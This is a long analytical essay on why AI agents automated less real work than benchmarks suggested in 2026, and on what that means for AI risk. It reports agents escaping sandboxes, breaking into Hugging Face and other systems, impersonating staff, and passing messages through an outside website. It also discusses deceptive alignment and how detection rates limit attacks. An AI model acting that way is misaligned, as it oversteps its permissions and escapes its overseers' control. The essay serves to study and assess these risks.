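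In 2025 agents showed little ability of this kind. Their work improved in 2026, but METR still found none of the AI evaluations designed by agents useful, and OpenAI's researchers credited people with nearly all the core ideas behind its models. In October Epoch AI answered the question of whether AI can automate AI research and development with "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise". Such claims are a problem for managers, who can't easily check whether an agent has done good work when quick feedback is missing.

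Weak strategic judgement remained an obstacle, though it is harder to measure than the others. Nobody has a time-horizon measure for it, so slow improvement could go unnoticed for a while. The executives Deloitte interviewed expected routine work to become increasingly autonomous and creative and strategic roles to still rely heavily on people.

### Scattered data and old processes

An agent that handles a late delivery may need the order from one system, the contract from another and the customer's complaints from someone's inbox. The systems may give the same customer different names, and only an experienced employee may know which record is correct. A more capable model can search faster, but it can't use information that it can't access or that nobody wrote down.

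Deloitte surveyed 501 senior managers and executives in the United States between April and June 2026. All worked on agent strategy or implementation at organisations that were at least testing agents. Only 15% had reached what Deloitte calls scaled adoption, with several agents coordinated across many workflows. Another 43% were expanding agents across functions, and 42% were still testing or had a few in use.

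The 15% is much lower than McKinsey's finding that 40% of large firms were scaling agents, mostly because Deloitte's definition is stricter. Deloitte's top two groups make up 58%, and about 55% of the large firms in McKinsey's survey that had agents were scaling them, so the two surveys agree fairly well.

When asked what was holding agents back, 72% of leaders pointed to scattered or inaccessible data, 70% to problems with trust and governance, and 67% to difficult or expensive integration. Deloitte also asked how prepared their organisations were in seven areas:

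| Area | Prepared or highly prepared for agents |
|---|---|
| Vision and strategy | 52% |
| Technology infrastructure | 48% |
| Data foundation | 42% |
| Risk, security and governance | 39% |
| Partnerships with other companies | 34% |
| Workforce | 25% |
| Business processes | 21% |

Some of these answers are hard to reconcile. If 42% have a prepared data foundation and 72% lack unified data, at least 14% must have given both answers. "Prepared" may mean only that a firm has made a start. Deloitte also sells advice on these problems, so it has a reason to emphasise them.

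Still, leaders felt much better prepared in strategy and technology than in the processes where agents would do the work. Even among organisations that had reached scaled adoption, only 46% considered their processes prepared.

Most firms were adding agents to existing processes, which Deloitte calls "layering". This is cheaper and shows results sooner, but limits what an agent can achieve. An expense claim might take ten days because it needs an hour of work and spends the rest of the time waiting for approvals. If an agent does the hour's work in five minutes, the claim still takes almost ten days. A larger improvement requires removing approvals, which means deciding who is responsible when something goes wrong.

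An AI architect at a healthcare company told Deloitte that redesigning processes was too expensive because the firm had to show returns within three to six months. 31% of leaders expected to rebuild at least half of their processes around agents within two years, and 74% expected to do so within four. These forecasts may be optimistic, since company reorganisations often run late, but they suggest that this obstacle takes years to weaken, even when models improve within months.

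Governance also remained an obstacle. In another Deloitte survey, of 3,235 business and technology leaders in 24 countries, only 21% said their organisation had mature rules for managing agents. These surveys show that the obstacle was still widespread in 2026, but not whether firms had made progress, because none of them repeats a question from 2024.

### Permission inside firms

Permission differs from the other obstacles because better agents can make it harder to get. An agent that can find and exploit a security flaw is more useful to a software company, but also more dangerous to leave unsupervised.

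Companies and users were giving agents more freedom until the summer of 2026, when VentureBeat's survey showed a sudden reversal. In July, 75% of organisations with autonomous agents said they let automated test results alone approve some changes to production systems (the live systems that customers and staff use), or were preparing to do so within a year. By August that share had fallen to 56%, while the share expecting to keep human approval for the foreseeable future had risen from 20% to 42%.

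The size of this change is doubtful. The August survey's 140 respondents were readers and panel members who chose to take part, and about 118 of them came from organisations with autonomous agents. The July survey questioned a separate group. More of the August respondents made the final decision on AI purchases, although Plumb notes that the share also fell among these decision-makers, from 88% to 61%. Reported use of OpenAI's evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59% between the two surveys. That many companies seem unlikely to have adopted the tools in a few weeks, so the two groups probably differed in other ways as well.

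The 56% also combines organisations that already allowed such changes (32%) with those preparing to (24%). The total can therefore fall because firms drop their plans, even if none withdraws an existing permission. The survey is reasonable evidence that firms became more cautious, but it only weakly suggests that they withdrew many of the permissions agents already had.

Respondents may have become more cautious because of security incidents. On 21 July OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face, and nine days later Anthropic disclosed break-ins by its own models. The timing fits this explanation, but the survey did not establish the cause.

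### Pauses at the AI companies

The AI companies restricted their own agents too, and there is much better evidence for this than for the change among other firms.

| Announced | Company | Restriction | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | OpenAI | Paused reinforcement learning for models it planned to release | Two weeks |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | Paused training of its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October |
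| September 2026 | OpenAI | Halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra followed seven weeks later |
| November 2026 | Anthropic | Delayed the pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, until January |
| November 2026 | Anthropic | Paused general release of new frontier models | Still in force at the end of November |
| November 2026 | Anthropic | Made staff wait before using a new model to develop its successors | 14 days for each model |

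After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI also stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research clusters. It assessed workloads individually before letting them resume. The September pause followed another escape, in which a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access.

During that pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training, but with internet access blocked.

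Other companies had similar problems. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists break-ins by Google's and Meta's models during security tests. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in October, agents in an outside company's safety evaluation probed Epoch AI's website and impersonated its staff but got no private data.

Anthropic's November measures were more precautionary. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no incident had caused the training delay and that the company wanted better security and alignment before training its next model. Alignment is the effort to make a model behave as people intend. *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) reports that Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional employees to this work, but that smaller-scale research continues.

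*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow by about 30% in six weeks, so a complete halt would forgo roughly that much growth. The actual loss is probably smaller because some research continues.

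The 14-day wait is smaller still, equivalent to about 9% growth in horizons. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that Amodei himself recommends 60 to 90 days. Horizons would grow by 46% to 76% in that time at the same pace.

So far, these restrictions have interrupted the use of agents but not reversed it. Even with the tighter controls, OpenAI's researchers gave their agents more work in October than in September, and the agents' success rates were well above March levels. Customers can also still use existing models while the release of new ones is paused. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic had updated its top models in recent months.

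The pauses could still get longer. Amodei rejects a complete stop to AI development but has said Anthropic will extend its training delay if safety and security have not improved enough by January.

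## Is the gap closing, steady or widening?

The gap probably didn't close between March and October 2026 at OpenAI, which has published the best records of this. Its agents completed more real work in October than in March, but to close the gap, they had to improve faster at real work than benchmark performance rose. The length of task they finished half the time grew slightly more slowly than the benchmark trend, and the length they finished 80% of the time grew much more slowly.

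Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, makes the most detailed case that the gap is widening. Naam, a futurist and science fiction writer who is usually optimistic about technology, believes that popular charts of AI progress badly overstate what AI can do at work, and that the error grows every month.

### How Naam gets his ratios

Naam starts with the 80% horizons he finds in company records, which are about 16 minutes at OpenAI (after he adjusts upward for faulty requests and tools) and nine minutes at Google.

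He then estimates what a benchmark would predict for the same agents, using Epoch's Capabilities Index. Among the models METR had tested, a gain of about five index points went with a doubling of the 80% horizon. If a model with index score *E*₀ has a horizon of *h*₀, a model with score *E* should have a horizon of

$$h = h_0 \times 2^{(E - E_0)/5}$$

Claude Mythos Preview has an 80% horizon of four hours on the chart Naam uses, so a model five points higher should reach eight hours. Naam's ratios imply that he used benchmark horizons of about 8.8 hours for OpenAI (33 × 16 minutes) and 6.2 hours for Google (41 × 9 minutes).

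The rule that a doubling takes five points is approximate, but it adds little error because 8.8 hours is not far beyond Mythos Preview's four hours. The OpenAI ratio would be 40 instead of 33 if a doubling took four points, and 29 if it took six. The choice of curve for METR's data matters more, since it could double the benchmark horizon and raise the ratio to as much as 66.

Naam criticises two other projections. Benjamin Todd used Anthropic's internal capability index to estimate that the strongest models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Naam calculates that the original *AI 2027* scenario overstates real task lengths more than a hundredfold. He acknowledges that its writers expected benchmark times and real times to differ, and that they have since revised their forecasts.

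He attributes the gap to a selection effect, because tasks that software can score leave out much of the mess of real work.

Naam argues that the gap is widening, citing OpenAI's 80% horizon, which grew far more slowly between June and October than either forecast predicted. OpenAI tightened its restrictions on agents in those months, which may have held them back on some tasks. If so, the slowdown would still count as a wider gap, but it would be weak evidence of whether the agents themselves were improving.

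Anthropic is missing from the comparison because it has not published similar records, and Naam criticises it for this. Its absence matters because METR found that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled. That surprised even some specialists; thezvi notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 15% to 30% in 2026. Naam was already sceptical of runaway progress before OpenAI's November figures appeared. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he estimated that AI's contribution to its own improvement would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He added that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be making the same mistake.

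### How much of the ratio is real

METR timed people who were new to the code, which probably explains part of the ratio and could account for a factor of up to ten. That correction applies in full only if OpenAI's estimates describe its own experienced researchers. If they describe a competent newcomer, the ratio stays at 33.

The 80% horizon also depends heavily on how many requests no agent could complete. If 10% of requests are impossible, an agent that finishes 46% of all tasks has finished 51% of the possible ones. Correcting OpenAI's October success rates in this way and refitting the curve raises the 80% horizon from 16 minutes to 26. If 20% are impossible, it rises to 44 minutes. Agents completed 79% of tasks in their best category, monitoring training runs, so the impossible share there cannot be much above 20%, though it could be higher in other kinds of work.

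A horizon of 44 minutes would reduce Naam's ratio to 12, and the full tenfold timing difference would reduce it further to 1.2. Measurement could therefore account for nearly the whole gap, but only if both corrections take their most favourable values. Naam already made some allowance for bad requests and found that the remaining uncertainty did not change his conclusions much.

AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* also provides direct evidence of a real gap. It describes a test in which researchers supplied the main research questions from two unpublished AI papers they had written. Agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of model use and computing power to answer them. The researchers reviewed the two papers the agents wrote and rejected both.

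Both agents stopped with hours left and more than half of their budget for model use unspent. They proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but soon dropped them on the basis of poor or artificial data. AI reviewers warned them about many of the problems that the human experts later raised, but the agents added caveats instead of changing course. Two papers are a small sample, and the human reviewers knew that AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. But these are failures of judgement, which a software benchmark with automatic scoring hardly tests.

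The gap may be wider in other occupations. The Gradient Updates newsletter essay *Where's my ten minute AGI?* points out that METR's horizons came from three collections of tasks in a narrow field, so they may not apply to work in general. Most emails take less than an hour to write, yet writing them is still an important part of billions of people's days. OpenAI's and Google's records don't show whether the gap is wider elsewhere, because they too come from technical work at AI companies.

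### From a ratio to a lag

A ratio *R* converts to a lag *L* through the benchmark's doubling time *T*:

$$L = T \log_2 R$$

With a doubling time of 3.6 months, Naam's ratios give the following lags:

| | Ratio | Doublings | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 33 | 5.0 | 18 months |
| Google | 41 | 5.4 | 19 months |
| OpenAI, without a tenfold timing difference | 3.3 | 1.7 | 6 months |
| Google, without a tenfold timing difference | 4.1 | 2.0 | 7 months |

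METR's older results allow a check that doesn't rely on Epoch's index or an assumed doubling time. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had an 80% horizon of 20 minutes on METR's tasks. Naam finds a slightly shorter horizon, 16 minutes, in OpenAI's records for October 2026, which puts performance on real work about 18 months behind performance on METR's tasks.

Whether an agent's real-world performance trails its benchmark results by 6 months or 18 matters a lot to an employer planning for next year. The available data don't show which figure is right, because nobody has timed the same people on both benchmark and real-world tasks.

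### Did the lag grow during 2026?

The trend is easier to estimate than the level, because a constant error in human task times cancels out.

From OpenAI's success rates in those two months, the 50% horizon on real tasks doubled in about 5 months and the 80% horizon in about 19. If the benchmark doubles every *T*<sub>b</sub> months and real performance every *T*<sub>d</sub> months, the lag grows over *m* months by

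$$\Delta L = m\left(1 - \frac{T_b}{T_d}\right)$$

At a 50% success rate, seven months of progress on real work equaled about five months of benchmark progress, so performance on real work fell another two months behind benchmark performance. At an 80% success rate, it equaled only 1.3 months, and the lag grew by 5.7 months. Agents' performance improved at both success rates even as the lag grew.

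The same levels in METR's table give a similar result for the 50% horizon. In March, OpenAI's agents were at about 50 minutes, which Claude 3.7 Sonnet had passed on the benchmark 13 months earlier. In October, they were at 2.2 hours, which GPT-5 had passed 14 months earlier. By this count, the lag grew by one month instead of two.

All of this is rough arithmetic from four percentages, and several assumptions could be wrong. Each row of the next table, except the last, changes one assumption.

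| Assumption | Change in lag at 50% success | Change in lag at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | +2.0 months | +5.7 months |
| Benchmark doubles every 4.3 months, not 3.6 | +1.0 | +5.4 |
| 10% of requests are impossible | +1.3 | +4.3 |
| 20% of requests are impossible | +0.6 | +2.8 |
| Harder tasks lowered October's success rates by 6 points | +0.1 | +4.1 |
| Better choice of tasks raised October's success rates by 6 points | +3.7 | +6.7 |
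| 20% are impossible and harder tasks cost 6 points | −1.4 | +0.6 |

The slower benchmark pace in the second row is based on Naam's rule of five points per doubling and Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year. Using OpenAI's internal estimate of 16.4 points a year instead gives a doubling time of about 3.7 months, close to the usual figure. The benchmark trend was uncertain during these months because the best models had nearly exhausted METR's older tasks. Kinniment and colleagues warn in the title of their November update that the relevant capabilities are "getting harder to measure".

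The rows on task difficulty reflect the argument that researchers give agents harder work as the agents improve. Six points is about a quarter of the improvement OpenAI recorded. If harder tasks hid that much progress, the lag at 50% success hardly changed. If researchers instead learned to pick tasks that suit agents, the lag grew by almost four months.

The lag at 50% success therefore stayed roughly steady, though it probably grew slightly. At 80% it grew in every version, though by less than a month in the most favourable one. The 80% result is the weaker measurement because it is an extrapolation. Naam is probably right that dependable performance is falling further behind the benchmarks, but his claim that the gap widens every month is too strong for work where success half the time is good enough.

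### Electricity and computers

Older technologies also took a long time to affect output. The best-known example is factory electrification, which the economic historian Paul David described in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), when economists were puzzled that computers had done so little for productivity. The first central power stations opened in London and New York in the early 1880s. In 1899, electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and it took roughly another two decades to reach half. The large gains in factory productivity came in the 1920s.

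David traced much of the delay to the buildings. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned long shafts, and belts carried the power to each machine. Many owners first replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts. The bigger gains came from giving each machine its own motor, which let owners build lighter, single-storey factories and arrange the machines in the order of the work. Few owners wanted to scrap a building that still worked, so much of the change had to wait for new buildings.

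Computers followed the same pattern over a shorter period. IBM introduced its personal computer in 1981, but American labour productivity growth did not pick up strongly until the mid-1990s. Productivity then grew nearly twice as fast as before for about a decade.

The analogy fits the reorganisation of work well. A firm that adds agents to an existing approval process is like a factory owner who attached a motor to the old shafts. New software projects also adopted agents much faster than established ones, and the software company that He and colleagues studied gained far more in its newer code. Older code slowed the change, as old factory buildings had.

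Uptake is different because a firm can start using an agent without rewiring anything. In *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024), the economists Bick, Blandin and Deming found that almost 40% of working-age American adults used generative AI less than two years after ChatGPT appeared. The internet had reached about 20% after two years, and the personal computer after three. Generative AI had an advantage because most people already had a computer or phone and internet access.

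Comparisons with electrification can still overstate how quickly AI is being adopted. David's factory figures measure the share of power that came from electric motors, which is closer to how heavily factories used electricity than to how many used it. The Census Bureau counts businesses with any recent use of AI, and by that standard a factory with one electric lamp would have counted as using electricity.

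Agents also improve much faster than motors did, and they can do some of the work of adapting old systems, such as writing software to connect them. Both could shorten the delay. But rapid improvement could also lengthen it if firms put off an expensive reorganisation because next year's agents may need a different one. History also doesn't prove that a boom will follow. In its early years, a technology that will never raise productivity looks the same as one that will raise it after 40 years, and economists have had more reason to study the successes.

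### A verdict for each measure

**The gap in uptake is closing.** By 2026, programmers' resistance to trying agents had largely disappeared. Other businesses are adopting AI more slowly, but their pace is increasing. If the share of US businesses using AI kept rising as it did between May and October, by about five percentage points in 22 weeks, it would pass half in late 2028, though this straight-line forecast is crude.

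**Depth of use is growing quickly, while the lag in completed work is roughly steady.** *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that agents' running time at OpenAI rose to 11 times its earlier level. Running time doubled about every six weeks between May and October, much faster than any benchmark trend. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* reports that the typical research employee's agents produced 124 times as much output in mid-August as in December.

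However, the 50% horizon is a better guide to how much useful work people get from agents than running time or volume of text, which measure how much work people give them. Researchers do report saving time. Testing an experimental tool can now take one day instead of several, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026). Outside the AI industry, large firms are extending their use of agents, but they publish too little about completed tasks for anyone to calculate a lag.

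**The gap in reliability is probably widening.** The 80% horizon in OpenAI's records barely changed while benchmark horizons nearly quadrupled. Rabanser and colleagues used a different method and found a similar result: reliability improved only slightly over two years of model releases. The main doubt is whether impossible requests and harder assignments are hiding progress. OpenAI could resolve much of this doubt by publishing success rates for tasks of 5 to 60 minutes, with the impossible requests removed.

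**Final output is furthest behind, and the gap is widening in most places where it has been measured.** Developers in the GitHub study increased the code they wrote far more than their releases, and the share of firms reporting any profit from AI did not rise even as more firms deployed agents. Anthropic may be an exception, since its models have improved almost twice as fast since October 2025, but that improvement is also measured by benchmarks. For ordinary firms, the gap cannot yet be expressed in months because profits and releases have no equivalent on METR's scale. If the history of electricity is any guide, profits and releases depend more on how quickly firms reorganise than on how quickly agents improve.

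## Should reassurance from the early shortfalls fade?

Reassurance from the early shortfalls should fade, though more for some dangers than for others. AI systems automated little work in 2025, but that would have happened whether the obstacles to automation were lasting or temporary. Many of these obstacles also affect only ordinary firms. For example, a company's lawyers may forbid its staff to use an agent, but they can't stop a criminal from using one. Unreliability and weak judgement are better reasons for reassurance, because they would also hamper an AI system that acted against its operators' wishes.

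### The reassurance argument

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. In 2024 and 2025, AI systems did well on tests but automated little ordinary work.
2. Friction, such as unreliability or lack of permission, caused this shortfall.
3. This friction will last, or will weaken only slowly.
4. The same friction would limit AI systems in dangerous tasks.
5. Therefore, dangerous AI will do much less harm than its test scores suggest, or will do it much later.

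Most people accept that the shortfall happened and that friction caused much of it, but they disagree about whether the friction will last and whether it applies to dangerous tasks.

*AI as Normal Technology*, by the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), makes the best-known case for slow effects. They compare AI to electricity and expect it to transform the economy over decades. Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review new work, illustrates the stages they describe. Training a new language model is invention, using it to build a legal research tool is innovation, and getting most law firms to use the tool is diffusion. Even when a new model appears suddenly, diffusion takes time because lawyers have to change their habits and firms their procedures.

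Development is also slow where mistakes are harmful. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, could learn chess within hours by playing against itself because losing a game did no harm. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle of practice and correction, but the process took more than two decades because developers had to keep each round safe.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about safety depends on the difference between capability, which is what an AI system can do, and power, which is its ability to change the world around it. People who fear superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) often assume that a capable enough system will gain power whatever anyone does, so they concentrate on giving it the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor expect capabilities to keep increasing but think people can stop them from turning into power. For example, a company can give an agent only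 the access its task requires, monitor its actions and install circuit breakers that halt it when it crosses a safety limit.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect a system to prove itself in minor tasks before anyone trusts it with important ones. Their example is a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before it controlled anything important. A system might instead behave well only until it gained power, which researchers call deceptive alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor treat this as an engineering problem, since developers can examine a model's internals and use other AI systems to detect deception.

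Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast doesn't depend on AI progress slowing down. Some readers warmed to their essay after being disappointed by OpenAI's GPT-5, but Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) replied in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that these readers may have misunderstood it. The limits the essay describes lie largely outside AI systems, in laws, habits and institutions, so a system can't remove them by improving its own design. This is a better reason to expect lasting friction than the shortfall of 2025, because it explains why the friction would persist as models improve.

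Narayanan and Kapoor are more careful about inferring safety from slow automation. The journalist Derek Thompson praised their essay but asked what would happen if it was wrong. He accepted its view of jobs but was much more worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons. In their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor agreed that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. Their case about misuse depends instead on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability. They therefore reject the fourth premise for deliberate misuse.

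Narayanan sometimes makes the point more broadly. In an interview with Yascha Mounk, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, he said that many bottlenecks separate AI's capabilities from its effects, "both good and bad", and that this is especially true of integrating AI usefully into the economy. Harmful systems may not have to satisfy customers, managers and regulators as useful ones do, and may only need to get past a weak password.

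### What the 2025 shortfall could show

An observation is good evidence for one explanation over another only if it is much more likely when the first is true. The low level of automation in 2025 fails this test. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique of the essay, similarly objects that AI's effects may be gradual at first without staying gradual.

Suppose that in early 2024 someone considered three hypotheses. With no lag, AI automates work as soon as it does well on tests. With a temporary lag, ordinary work follows a few years later. With lasting obstacles, AI still automates little work in 2035. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each hypothesis *H* after seeing the evidence *E*:

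$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{\sum_i P(E \mid H_i)\,P(H_i)}$$

You multiply each starting probability by the chance of seeing the evidence if that hypothesis were true, then scale the results so they add up to 100%. The numbers below are only illustrative.

| Hypothesis | Probability in early 2024 | Chance of little automation in 2025 | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lag | 20% | 10% | 3% |
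| Temporary lag | 40% | 85% | 46% |
| Lasting obstacles | 40% | 95% | 51% |

The shortfall raises the probability of lasting obstacles from 40% to 51%, mostly because it makes the no-lag hypothesis much less likely. The probability of a temporary lag also rises for this reason, from 40% to 46%. People who had expected AI to transform work at once should have changed their minds in 2025, but the shortfall provided very little evidence about how long the obstacles would last.

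The evidence from 2026 separates the two remaining hypotheses better. With the no-lag hypothesis set aside, lasting obstacles start at 53%. Each new observation multiplies the odds of lasting obstacles by the ratio of its chances under the two hypotheses. The chances are again illustrative:

| Observation | Chance with lasting obstacles | Chance with a temporary lag | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided success on two- to four-hour tasks at OpenAI doubles in seven months | 30% | 75% | 0.4 |
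| Programmers take up agents within about a year | 50% | 80% | 0.63 |
| The 80% horizon on OpenAI's real tasks barely moves | 60% | 30% | 2 |
| The share of firms reporting profit from AI stays flat | 90% | 75% | 1.2 |

The four ratios multiply to 0.6, which lowers the probability of lasting obstacles from 53% to 40%. Flat profits are weak evidence of lasting obstacles because firms would need several years to reorganise even if the lag were temporary. The success rates at OpenAI are stronger evidence that the lag is temporary, because agents improved on work that nobody had prepared as a test.

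The result depends most on the 80% horizon, which is an extrapolation. Someone who considers it too uncertain to use would change its ratio from 2 to 1, lowering the probability of lasting obstacles to 25%. A ratio of 4, which someone might choose if they found it very convincing, would raise the probability to 57%, slightly higher than before the 2026 evidence. Two of the observations also come from the same OpenAI records, so multiplying their ratios as if they were independent overstates their combined weight.

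Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably object to the first ratio. They expect capabilities to improve quickly while the economy changes slowly, so better agents at an AI company aren't strong evidence against their view. They suggest watching how fast people adopt AI for tasks where mistakes do serious harm, and by April 2025 they had seen no rapid adoption of that kind. The 2026 surveys of ordinary firms still mostly fit their view, but programming fits it less well.

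You would also expect this mixed result if some obstacles are temporary and others last. In that case, it matters for safety which obstacles would restrain a dangerous system.

### Which obstacles would also limit dangerous AI?

The table sorts the main obstacles by whether they would limit a person misusing AI or an AI system acting against its operators' wishes.

| Obstacle | Person misusing AI | AI system acting against its operators |
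|---|---|---|
| Unreliability | Partly, but the person can try again | Yes, if someone notices the failures |
| Weak judgement | Partly, but the person can supply it | Yes, especially in long plans |
| Human checking | Only if the AI company monitors use | Yes, if people see the actions in time |
| Withheld access | Only if the target's defences hold | Only if the system cannot break out |
| Customers' caution | No | Mostly no |
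| Liability rules | Hardly | Only through the company responsible |
| Processes designed for people | No | Mostly no |

Cautious customers, liability rules and old processes explain much of the slow automation at ordinary firms, but they offer little protection against attackers who use AI. In Mowshowitz's *AI #193*, the head of the freight company Flexport describes a large European logistics firm that said it could not use AI because of Germany's works councils, which represent employees. The councils may delay automation at that firm for years, but they cannot stop someone from using an AI agent to attack it.

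Liability also restrains some uses of AI more than others. Narayanan and Kapoor note that malpractice law and professional codes discourage doctors from leaving decisions to a chatbot. Liability does less to deter a criminal, who is already breaking the law. Nobody can sue an AI system, though liability can still make the company that runs it more careful.

Caution does offer some protection. If a power company never installs an agent, an AI system has to break in before it can do damage there. Old processes can help too, because a payment that needs two signatures gives two people a chance to stop it. Narayanan and Kapoor count such financial controls among society's defences. But these controls work only if people keep doing the checks, and firms often want to remove those steps when they reorganise around agents.

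#### Unreliable agents can still do harm

An employer needs an agent to succeed nearly every time, whereas an attacker may need it to succeed only once. Suppose each attempt at a break-in succeeds with probability *p*, and the defenders notice a failed attempt with probability *d* and then end the attack. If the attempts are independent and the attacker can keep trying, the chance of getting in before being noticed is

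$$P = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)d}$$

| Success per attempt | 1% of failures noticed | 10% noticed | 50% noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 84% | 34% | 10% |
| 50% | 99% | 91% | 67% |

No firm would rely on an agent that succeeds 5% of the time, but an attacker using one could usually break in through repeated attempts if monitoring were weak. Good monitoring makes a large difference at that success rate. At 50% success, the attacker would probably get in even if defenders noticed half of all failed attempts. A short 80% horizon is therefore much less reassuring about break-ins than about office work.

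The calculation overstates the attacker's chances by assuming that attempts are independent. Agents fail some tasks every time, so repeating those tasks won't help. Defenders also usually have several layers of protection, so a single success may achieve little.

Long plans are harder to carry out in secret, because small chances of a noticeable mistake add up over many steps. Agents also have weak judgement, and they handle slow, ambiguous feedback badly, which makes it hard for them to gain lasting influence over a government or company. An agent attacking a computer system learns at once whether it got in, much like a programming agent whose code passes or fails a test. Agents' current weaknesses therefore protect people much better from a takeover than from hacking.

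#### What happened when agents lacked permission

In 2026, agents under test at several companies reached outside systems without authorisation. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue,” But Recent Developments Lead Increasingly-Concerned Researchers* (Moody, 2026) reports three major incidents by early September. In each, agents escaped a sandbox, a restricted environment meant to contain them, and then took unapproved actions. Last Week in AI (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed nine misalignment incidents later that month, though "misalignment" can also cover much milder behaviour.

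Moody objects to calling the agents "rogue" because the word attributes human motives to software. In one of the cases he describes, agents used an outside website as a message board while working on assigned tasks, which is quite different from planning to seize power. Some of the tests involved hacking, so they don't show how often agents doing office work would behave this way.

Still, the cases are direct evidence that withholding access does not always keep agents out. Ordinary firms can keep an agent out of their systems by not installing it, but several organisations found agents in theirs that they had never installed. In Narayanan and Kapoor's terms, capability turned into a small amount of power without the people affected adopting the agents.

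As they predicted in their paperclip robot example, the companies responded to bad behaviour by stopping some work and redesigning their safeguards. But OpenAI's pauses lasted only days or weeks, and its agents already had powerful computers and tools when the bad behaviour began. Moody also reports that OpenAI seems to have known about one incident for many months before the public did, so the incident would not have reduced public trust during that time.

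Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that further evidence could show the true risk to be zero. They contrast this with nuclear war, where more observation would not remove the uncertainty. The 2026 cases are the kind of evidence they wanted. These cases make it harder to believe that agents will stay within their limits by default, but they don't show that an agent would hide its aims for months to gain control.

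#### Slow adoption can weaken defences

Narayanan and Kapoor would guard against misuse mainly with defences at the target, such as email filters and software that finds security flaws. AI can improve these defences. Google, for example, has added language models to its tools for testing open-source software.

But defenders also have to adopt AI. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that publicly available AI is at most a few months behind the best models. If attackers gain a new capability within months and hospitals take years to improve their defences, slow adoption makes hospitals less safe. Software makers can reduce the danger by fixing flaws for all their customers at once, and Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to encourage defenders to use AI. Their safety argument therefore depends on defenders adopting AI faster than their economic argument implies.

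### Whose adoption matters?

The average firm's use of AI is a good guide to AI's effect on jobs and productivity, but a poor way to predict how fast AI itself will improve, because the companies that build AI can use a new model as soon as they finish it.

Firms vary widely in how much they use coding agents. Dean Ball of OpenAI, quoted by Mowshowitz, says he still occasionally meets Fortune 100 companies that use none. Mowshowitz's *AI #190* reports that a small team at Anthropic took five months to build an internal replacement for GitHub, designed for the amount of code the company now produces. AI companies are already rebuilding their tools around agents, whereas factories took decades to reorganise around electric motors.

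In February 2026, the Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* forecast that each leading AI company's effective workforce, counting agents, would grow from thousands to tens of thousands within a year or two, then to hundreds of thousands. Measured by running time alone, that was plausible by autumn. At OpenAI's October rate of 5.7 agent workdays per researcher, 2,000 researchers would have had agents running for as many hours as 11,400 full-time workers. Running time is a poor measure of useful work, however.

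Narayanan and Kapoor think risks come mainly from deploying AI, so they consider the speed of development less important. But development and deployment are hard to separate inside an AI company. An agent that writes training code is part of development, but it is also in use, with access to valuable systems. The unauthorised actions of 2026 happened before any customer was using the agents involved.

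In their 2025 guide, they also said their view was more likely to be wrong if AI achieved recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors that then do the same. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, told a machine-learning conference in July that the framework holds "unless and until" that happens. He took the possibility seriously but wasn't very worried about it, and he argued that no laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work. He could be right about jobs even if progress inside AI companies sped up sharply.

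#### The forecasters who see acceleration

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the break may be close. In his view, METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled puts the company several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. He says a naive extrapolation would put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, and he sees no clear bottleneck. He already expected something similar, so the report changed his forecast only slightly. Later in November, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI #195* that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if the trends continued, but also that they might not.

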